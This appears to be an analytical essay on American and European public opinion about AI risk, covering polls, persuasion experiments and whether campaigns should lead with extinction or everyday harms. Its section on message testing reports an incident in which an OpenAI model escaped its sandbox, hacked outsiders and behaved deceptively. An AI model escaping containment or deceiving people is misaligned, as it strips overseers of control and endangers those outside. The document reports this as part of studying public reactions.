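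Sponsors also choose what to emphasise. The institute claims in one of its report's headings that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but in its own figures Republican support is 61% for government-led standards and 49% for coordinating with allies.

Some pollsters do mention a tradeoff. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slow development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose careful development over racing to stay ahead of countries like China. But people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't see slower development as a drawback. Support might well drop if the tradeoff were higher taxes or a new cancer drug arriving five years late.

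### Why agreement doesn't make AI a priority

To measure the salience of AI, pollsters have to ask people to compare it with other issues. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, did this in June 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. They did so even though only 31% felt confident that AI would benefit humanity, and around 60% in this and other polls said they were concerned about losing control of it.

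Internet searches fit the same pattern. Few people searched for "AI extinction" even after the open letters of 2023 and the first international AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

A year later, AI was more prominent in the news but not much higher among people's priorities. Two more American polls support the low figures from the midterms. Jain reports that only 6% of registered voters in *The Argument*'s poll put AI among their top two issues. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running series that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, 1% or less each month named computers or technology. The series has no separate category for AI.

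In the autumn, Gallup also asked voters how important particular issues were to their midterm vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest.

Gallup's open-ended question probably slightly understates AI's importance to the public. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks may answer "jobs", and someone living near a data centre may answer "the cost of living". Gallup would count both as economic concerns, even though AI caused them. But this can't explain why people who expect AI to cause human extinction don't mention AI, because that fear doesn't fit under another category.

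In Jain's figures, 27% of all voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 25% thought it likely but didn't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4% or so of all voters put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, which is roughly one in eighteen of the remaining voters. Because the figures are rounded, the two rates could be the same. If so, voters who expect extinction are hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

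That is bad news for a campaign that relies on persuasion alone. One possible reason is that many people who answer "likely" in a survey don't have a settled belief, because they have never had to think about the question and their answer has no consequences for them. Jain suggests another reason, that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. On this view, AI could become a major issue very quickly after some event, and today's polls would give little warning. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis.

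### Differences by party, sex and income

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). That gap had closed by 2025, and in June 2026, 56% of Democrats were mainly concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans may have widened since. In a poll from the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. The two pollsters use different methods, so some of the change may not be real. But between the two polls, heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing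 too fast*. This could explain the drop among Republicans, if some of them took their cue from him.

So far, Democrats and Republicans disagree more about the dangers of AI than about what to do. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and the gap over economic inequality was 30 points. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and the AI Policy Institute found a five-point gap on the off switch. More Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72% to 61%). In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

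Women worry more about AI than men do. The AI Policy Institute found 65% of women and 47% of men more concerned than excited, a gap twice as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans in the same poll. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* also reported that women were more likely to say the use of AI is moving too fast, and the Seismic Foundation found women more worried across the five countries it surveyed.

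Polls disagree about whether older or younger people worry more about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, concern rises from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. In the ABC poll, however, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern about speed among the young. The ABC and AP-NORC polls used random samples, which is a reason to prefer them, but Fox News, like the AI Policy Institute, found the oldest voters more worried. Young people use AI more and may enjoy it themselves while disliking its effect on society, so the results may depend on which of the two a poll asks about.

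There is less evidence on income. Poorer people in the Seismic Foundation's survey were substantially more worried about AI's negative effects, while optimists tended to be men and better off. Richer people were also more likely to trust existing institutions, so part of the difference may come from how people feel about those in charge rather than from their beliefs about AI. The difference can disappear when people are asked about particular dangers. In the ABC poll, majorities in every income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and people with high and low incomes were about equally likely to expect it to increase inequality.

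## Can a campaign change what people think about AI risk?

A talk, article or video can make people think AI is more dangerous, at least for a few minutes. Several research teams have measured this effect since 2022, but they questioned people straight after the message, so we can learn little from their results about what anyone believed a month later. Research on other political subjects gives some idea of how much of the effect would have lasted, and how weakly people's beliefs are related to what they do.

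### A lecture at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a short talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's beliefs before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. The median estimate of how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

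The change was smaller than those two figures imply. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Those who knew least about the subject moved furthest:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
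|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All of these groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to move does not by itself explain why the newcomers moved further. The pattern fits Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject. The drop among experts comes from just two people.

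This audience was unusual, though. Its members had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement. People who would never go to such a talk might react quite differently.

The study also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the message. Some people change their answers when asked the same question twice, and others may have felt they should agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the published figures are too high. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

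### The Doomsday packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided the problem of a willing audience by paying Americans on Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants, to read about AI. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms affects what readers think of it. Of their 815 participants, 718 read neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read, for example, that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured the view that the choice of words had no meaningful effect.

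The other 97 people read three articles about severe dangers from AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. They used it to test whether one sitting could change anyone's views at all. Afterward, readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for the first change was very strong, with the data about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. A small change can also produce a ratio this high, so it doesn't show how far opinions moved.

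The result was inconclusive for the belief most campaigners in the field care about, that humans could lose control of AI. The packet also did little to change views on whether AI will replace human workers.

The finding about safety testing is less certain than the one about society. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after they read, always in the same order, so confidence could have seemed to fall only because people tend to answer the later questions more pessimistically. A comparison with the readers of the neutral articles could have checked for this, but Hou and colleagues only tested whether the Doomsday group's own answers had changed. If the loss of confidence is real, it might make people more willing to support a pause, or less interested in a law that relies on testing.

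Participants also had to answer at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly to be included. The experiment therefore measured how careful readers respond, and few people read news stories that carefully.

### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper summary* reports on ten surveys of 50 people each that tested the effect of real news items in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

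The Observatory also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction. After the article or video, an average of 40% of each group either mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up their list. But the Observatory counted people who moved AI down the list together with those who didn't change their answer, so even people answering at random would seem to have become more aware.

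Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports an April 2023 test of seven more items on 350 Americans. Concern about AI rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The Observatory suspected that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because an article and a video from Fox News, the outlet participants trusted least, raised concern least. But Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, more than any other item, while another *Time* article raised it by about four. With only one or two items per outlet and 50 people per item, the Observatory could not separate the effect of an outlet's reputation from the effect of the argument's quality.

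Neither study had a control group, and a reader of the first study pointed out that Prolific's users are more educated and more liberal than the public.

### Adding a comparison

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a less formal poll, gave each participant one of ten short arguments that AI might threaten humanity or, for comparison, an argument about AI's contribution to making music, which was also presented as a reason to worry. Of all participants, 20% raised their estimate of the danger, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The ten genuine arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points.

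The music argument did worse than most of the others but better than two of the genuine ones, and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. The least effective argument was that experts are worried. One reader suggested that participants may have found it reassuring, because it mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants' own estimates averaged 24%.

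An early round of the same poll showed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The sample is very small, but most campaigners can expect public rebuttals, and neither the Observatory's participants nor the Doomsday readers saw any in the same sitting.

The AI Impacts poll also casts doubt on Wilson's finding that 79% of readers said they were more concerned. That is about four times the share of people in the poll who raised their estimates. The texts and questions differed, but it is easy to say "more concerned" out of politeness.

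Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran by far the largest experiments on AI risk, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see different sets of five headlines with their opening lines, or no headlines. Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker and might have been due to chance.

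This experiment is the best evidence that publicity can change beliefs about AI risk, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. The effect was modest, but participants saw only five headlines, which take a minute or two to read. A campaign could repeat them for months, though the effect would not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of headlines.

### How quickly persuasion fades

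All of these teams measured beliefs in the same sitting as the message. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes several reasons such effects might not last. People may give the answer they think the researchers want, and stop once that pressure is gone. They may forget what they learned. They may also hear the opposing argument, which is more likely now that the AI industry pays for its own political advertising.

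In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion articles on political issues, or none, and later followed up with them. About 50% of the control group agreed with a given article's position, compared with 65–70% of those who had just read it, according to the NZ Herald. The gap shrank by about half within ten days and then hardly changed up to day 30. The researchers estimated that changing a mind this way costs between 50 cents and $3, based on the cost of producing an article and its likely readership, as the World Economic Forum (2018) reported.

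If beliefs about AI faded at the same rate, the Observatory's 6.8-point increase would shrink to about 3.4 points a month later. The true figure could be lower, because the Observatory, unlike Coppock and colleagues, had no control group.

### Votes and doorstep conversations

Political campaigns have a much worse record when researchers count votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field studies, most of them experiments in which real campaigns contacted some voters and left similar ones alone. They also ran nine studies of their own. They concluded that letters, phone calls and visits have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. The average effect in the earlier studies was one extra vote for every 800 people contacted in the last two months before the election, which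 is too small to distinguish from zero.

Some campaigns persuaded people when they started earlier, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman attribute this to the party label on the ballot and the weeks of news coverage before a vote. By then, most voters have heard all the information they want to remember, and party loyalty determines the rest of their choice.

On ballot measures, by contrast, which carry no party label, contact from a campaign moved the vote by an average of about 3.2 percentage points. Twelve of the 23 estimates behind that average come from a single experiment with letters, so it is less reliable than an average from 23 separate experiments would be. It is still encouraging for campaigners who can put a question about AI directly to voters, as opponents of data centres did in November 2026. Beliefs about AI risk should also be easier to change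 than votes for a candidate, as long as neither party has made them part of its identity.

Conversations can have a lasting effect on people's views, even on divisive subjects. Segerie cites a method called deep canvassing in his case for repeated meetings with officials. Canvassers ask voters about their own experiences, tell stories in return and avoid judging what they hear. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments that tested the method on 6,869 voters' attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people. The conversations about immigrants lasted 11 minutes on average and increased support for more welcoming policies by 0.08 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary.

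A shift of 0.08 would move someone from the exact middle of public opinion to ahead of about 53% of people. On average, 29% of people who had talked about something unrelated strongly supported a given policy, compared with 33% of those who had the full conversation. Canvassers therefore gained about one strong supporter for every 25 people who opened the door, including people who then refused to talk. The difference was still there more than four months later.

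Conversations that used the same arguments without the stories had no detectable effect. Showing voters a video of a transgender woman describing her own experience worked about as well as exchanging personal stories, which would make the method easier to copy. But nobody has lived through human extinction, so advocates can't film a similar first-hand account of it. People also resist changing their minds about immigrants partly because they would have to admit they had been unfair to someone, and few people have that reason to resist a warning about AI. The 0.08 figure is therefore at best a rough guide to what the same effort would achieve on AI risk.

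### From belief to salience and action

All the evidence above about AI concerns what people believe. After the event, 96% of the Harvard audience accepted the statement that AI risk should be a "global priority", but even this result measures only agreement.

The Observatory's list of extinction threats comes closer to measuring salience, since it records whether people name AI without a prompt. Before seeing any article or video, about 7% of participants named AI in December 2022 and 12% did in April 2023. Later surveys with the same question produced the figures in the titles of Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and its 2026 article, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The rise is large, but the 2026 article says faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI may have caused the latest part of it. The question also compares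 AI only with other ways the human race could end, so someone might put AI first on that list and still never think about it when voting.

A single reading session is a poor test of salience because agenda-setting depends on repeated coverage. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites films such as *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary on climate change, as successes in making people care about an issue. Films like these also generate weeks of news coverage and conversation, which an experiment on individual viewers would miss.

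Making a danger feel close may help, but it doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), University of Michigan researchers had people work with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with reading a short description, writing the stories made the risks feel closer by almost the same amount for science funding (0.36 standard deviations) and satellite security (0.38). But the effect on policy views was 0.54 for satellite security and only 0.16 for science funding.

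The link between belief and action may be weaker still. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults for about seven minutes about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers then invited participants to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, but raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations.

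The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. A mixture of all the methods raised it by almost 24. The researchers compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action.

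Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Most Americans already want AI regulated, so a campaign that asks these supporters to do something specific might achieve more than one that gives them more reasons to worry. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation, so the same request might get far fewer signatures from people who are free to leave.

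## Should campaigns talk about extinction or about jobs and children?

Campaigners who fear human extinction from AI must decide whether to lead with that or with jobs, children and electricity bills, which voters worry about more. The Seismic Foundation compared these messages in October 2025 and concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to engage people.

### The Seismic message test

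*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They recruited 1,063 Americans from five online survey panels.

People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. The researchers therefore used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which forces a choice. On each of 15 screens, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Each respondent saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times, and each pair of messages appeared together about 625 times.

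The simplest way to turn these choices into a score is:

Score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose people saw a message 3,500 times, and chose it as the most compelling 1,200 times and the least compelling 600 times. Its score would be (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or about +0.17. A theme's score is the average of its three messages' scores. Because people choose one most compelling and one least compelling message on every screen, the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. Some themes must therefore score below zero, even if people found every message convincing.

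Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children all did about equally well. Mental health did badly largely because of one odd message, in which AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one sentence can change a theme's score a lot, and odd wording may also have lowered the score for existential risk.

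In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their summary that it did worst in every group, and Transformer repeated this as a finding about the public's concerns. Inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34, and weapons of mass destruction mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaign aimed at students therefore has less reason to avoid talking about extinction than one aimed at pensioners.

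Respondents in the test judged what would move them, but the test didn't measure whether they acted. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the most persuasive message may not be the best at getting people to sign. The result for jobs is an especially doubtful guide to action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they may do that instead of contacting a politician.

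Average scores can also hide the small minority that a protest movement needs. Suppose 3% of people would march against extinction while everyone else finds the idea silly, and 60% find jobs the most compelling theme but would never march. MaxDiff would rank jobs far above extinction, although only the extinction message would get anyone to march.

The researchers also didn't ask people afterwards how worried they were about extinction. We can't tell from the ranking whether someone who joins a campaign over jobs later starts to care about losing control of AI, which is what most of the safety field needs to know.

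A different method can also make a theme look stronger. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* asked American voters whether they agreed with a set of statements. The two with the highest net agreement were warnings that AI was working against the working man and installing a rich and powerful elite. Inequality did poorly in Seismic's test, but the two results are compatible, because people can agree with a complaint and still find it a weaker reason to act than the danger to their children.

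### Why extinction scored badly

The Seismic researchers give three psychological explanations, but admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, so when they hear that AI could kill everyone, they protect themselves by dismissing the message and holding on to what they already believe. But people evidently can respond to a message about death. The children theme involves death too. Focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots, and internet searches about AI and suicide jumped after Raine's death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about mental health and inequality.

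The researchers also blame people's poor grasp of exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people guess far too low. This may explain why superhuman AI seems remote, but jobs came first even though forecasts of mass unemployment depend on much the same rapid progress.

Their third explanation is that people engage more easily with topics they can relate to their own lives, such as work and childhood, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the ranking but not the middle. Nuclear and biological weapons ranked above mental illness, even though far more people have experience of mental illness.

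All three explanations have trouble accounting for the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*, which the researchers themselves cite as a success, because its subject was mass death on a scale nobody had experienced. The researchers reply in a footnote that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a reasonable defence of the third explanation, though few of the film's American viewers had lived in a bombed city. It doesn't defend the first, because the viewers had not avoided thinking about their own deaths.

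A simpler explanation is that people find extinction less believable. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, participants rated existential risks as clearly less likely than AI's present harms. They expected the two to have about equally large impacts, so they may not have been picturing the end of humanity.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) somewhat supports this explanation. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The July script described present problems and then argued that people should also worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

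In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with a real event, the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked outsiders and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to them, and they started to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Engagious had expected present harms to be enough to make people receptive, but found that it needed a real incident as well.

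The groups were small, there was no control group, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood. It also never tried a script that began with the incident and left out jobs and children, so the order it recommends may be unnecessary. Still, a campaign that can make extinction believable may not have to choose between talking about extinction and talking about everyday harms.

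Engagious also found that participants supported all six policies it described, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that only needs support for those rules could leave extinction out, but one that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence would find the ban much harder to explain without mentioning extinction.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

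For years, critics said that warnings about extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that talk of a rogue superintelligence could draw regulators, researchers and the public away from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments to test this. They showed some groups headlines about existential risks, others headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others headlines about AI's benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated AI's dangers.

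If warnings about extinction were a distraction, people who read them should have become less concerned about present harms. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with no headlines. The last column comes from the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
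| How likely those harms are (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall, which disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. They had planned 69 tests, so a few striking results were likely by chance. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18-point rise was clearly more than chance. Reading about extinction therefore left people about as worried about present harms as before, or slightly more.

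The experiments can't tell us whether warnings about extinction lead ministers with limited time, or foundations with limited money, to neglect present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, raises this concern about funding and regulators. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, thinks the argument has failed there too. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he said that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work, despite being unwilling to cooperate.

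By contrast, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks arguments about AI ethics made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration that officials wouldn't listen to warnings about extinction either. Both men are giving their impressions of politics, which are much weaker evidence than an experiment.

Campaigners who plan to lead with jobs need to know whether talk of present harms makes people less worried about extinction. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't cover this reverse effect. They did collect suitable data, because one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. They chart that group's ratings but don't estimate the effect in their article. The data are public, so someone could calculate it, but nobody appears to have published a direct answer.

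Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning people to hear about jobs, extinction, both or neither, then asking a month later how worried they are about each danger. They could also ask people to choose between a law that protects workers and one that limits the most powerful models, because someone can remain just as worried about extinction and still decide that the worker protection law is good enough.

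### Building one coalition

Issue bundling means reaching people on AI risk through something they already care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* compares it to environmental politics, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supplies grew into one lasting political cause. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could similarly lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks.

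The researchers admit that the process could stall at age limits for chatbots. The danger exists for every concern that a campaign might borrow. These are some illustrations:

| What brings people in | A response that does little about extinction | A response that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Children's safety | Age limits on chatbots | Tests and audits before release |
| Jobs | Guaranteed work and income | Slower development of new models |
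| Data centres | A local ban that moves construction elsewhere | A national limit on computing power for training |

Messages in the middle column often win votes. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, tested more than 1,000 political videos for their effect on support for Democrats. Its *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. One example promises a new job to anyone who loses theirs to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit. It doesn't mention making AI safe, so a candidate could win on that programme without any obligation to safety campaigners.

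Leicht fears this capture, but organisers who favour a broad coalition reply that safety campaigners can't avoid it by staying away. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. He attributes lost jobs, surveillance and data centres to the same cause, an unaccountable group of billionaires with too much power. Transformer gives the example of an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data centre is being built behind the school and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants campaigners to seek out people with any of these worries.

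McCoy's diagnosis leaves out part of the problem. An AI system nobody can control would be just as dangerous if a public agency or a workers' cooperative had built it. Public ownership might satisfy people who joined to take power away from billionaires, but it would not satisfy people who fear extinction. A freeze on AI could also eliminate jobs if investment collapsed, and then the unions and the safety campaigners would want different things.

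The two sides partly disagree about probabilities. Let p₁ be the chance that a campaign on extinction alone wins a law against it, p₂ the chance that a broad coalition wins some AI law, and q the chance that strict limits on dangerous AI survive in that law. Bundling gives the better chance of strict limits if

p₂ × q > p₁

Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign on extinction alone has a 5% chance of passing a law and a coalition has a 30% chance. Bundling is then better if the limits survive more than one time in six. The limits would have to survive more often than that if a law without them also made politicians think they had finished with AI. Leicht expects the limits to survive rarely, while McCoy thinks a campaign on extinction alone has almost no chance. Neither has much evidence, because Congress hasn't yet passed a broad AI law for them to examine.

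The choice of partners also affects which party will listen. One of Transformer's readers warned that a movement that adds AI to a list of left-wing causes will not persuade a right-wing administration, and suggested appealing to conservatives' own priorities. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows that a coalition of left and right is possible, at least on paper. Its signatories include an institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and several parents' groups, alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. But signing a statement requires little of an organisation, and the coalition will face a harder test when a bill forces its members to give something up.

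### The National Walkout to Freeze AI

On October 20, 2026, an American group called Irreplaceable tried bundling on a national scale, with protesters in 50 cities and college campuses demanding a freeze on AI development. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions founded the group, which had launched only that August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

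Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* begins much as Seismic would advise, with anger in 2026 over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and children. In 2027 the group plans to bring unions, parents, nurses and faith leaders together to agree on a federal programme, and in 2028 to press election candidates to support it. By 2030 it aims to have binding rules, including a legal barrier to AI that endangers humanity. Preventing extinction is therefore part of the plan from the start, but a coalition that doesn't yet exist would have to keep it there for three years.

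The walkout's publicity did the opposite of what Seismic recommends. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* opened with quotations from people at the AI companies. In one, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Jobs, climate and surveillance came further down. The organisers modelled the walkout on the nuclear freeze campaign of 1982, which had also warned directly about annihilation. Engagious' July tests suggest that quotations from company leaders work better on liberals, so they may suit a campus protest but not a campaign seeking a national majority.

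Many people would have encountered a different message. A notice for an MIT workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), invited students to discuss labour, democracy and inequality, and then to help organise the walkout. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) told listeners to expect speeches about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. Outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

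About two dozen people came to that rally, and dozens walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus, as News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports. If the average site drew 25 to 50 people, the total would have been between 1,250 and 2,500. In March, a San Francisco protest by Stop the AI Race, which focuses on superintelligence, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The walkout's broader message did not bring a bigger crowd to OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the March protest was on a Saturday and had no competing events across the country, while the walkout was on a Tuesday.

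Breadth may have helped more in recruiting organisations than in drawing crowds. Irreplaceable eventually listed 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. Stop the AI Race was also a partner, so the safety campaigners gained allies with far more members than they have. But most of the partners are progressive, and one is called Schools Drop ICE, after the immigration agency, so a conservative who fears superintelligence could easily have felt unwelcome.

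Groups outside the coalition that campaign on present harms can also take the larger danger seriously. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group known for campaigns against surveillance, issued *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) after company leaders called for a slowdown. Its director, Evan Greer, distrusts the executives but believes them about the danger, and wants rules that cover future harm as well as the harm they have already done.

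### Whether it is honest

Sherman told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners need to take "side roads" to reach that issue. Someone who believes that AI threatens jobs is being honest when he says so, even if another danger worries him more. Coalitions have long included people who want the same law for different reasons, and nobody expects a union leader to list all her reasons in order of importance.

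Campaigning on popular concerns becomes dishonest when campaigners make claims they don't believe, or hide what they will use people's support for. An organiser who privately thinks data centres use a trivial amount of water should not print signs about water just because they are popular. If a mother signs a petition for safer children's chatbots and the organiser tells a senator that this mother wants a worldwide halt to AI, he has misrepresented her. A practical test is whether supporters would still sign if they knew the organiser's main reason and what he planned to do with their names.

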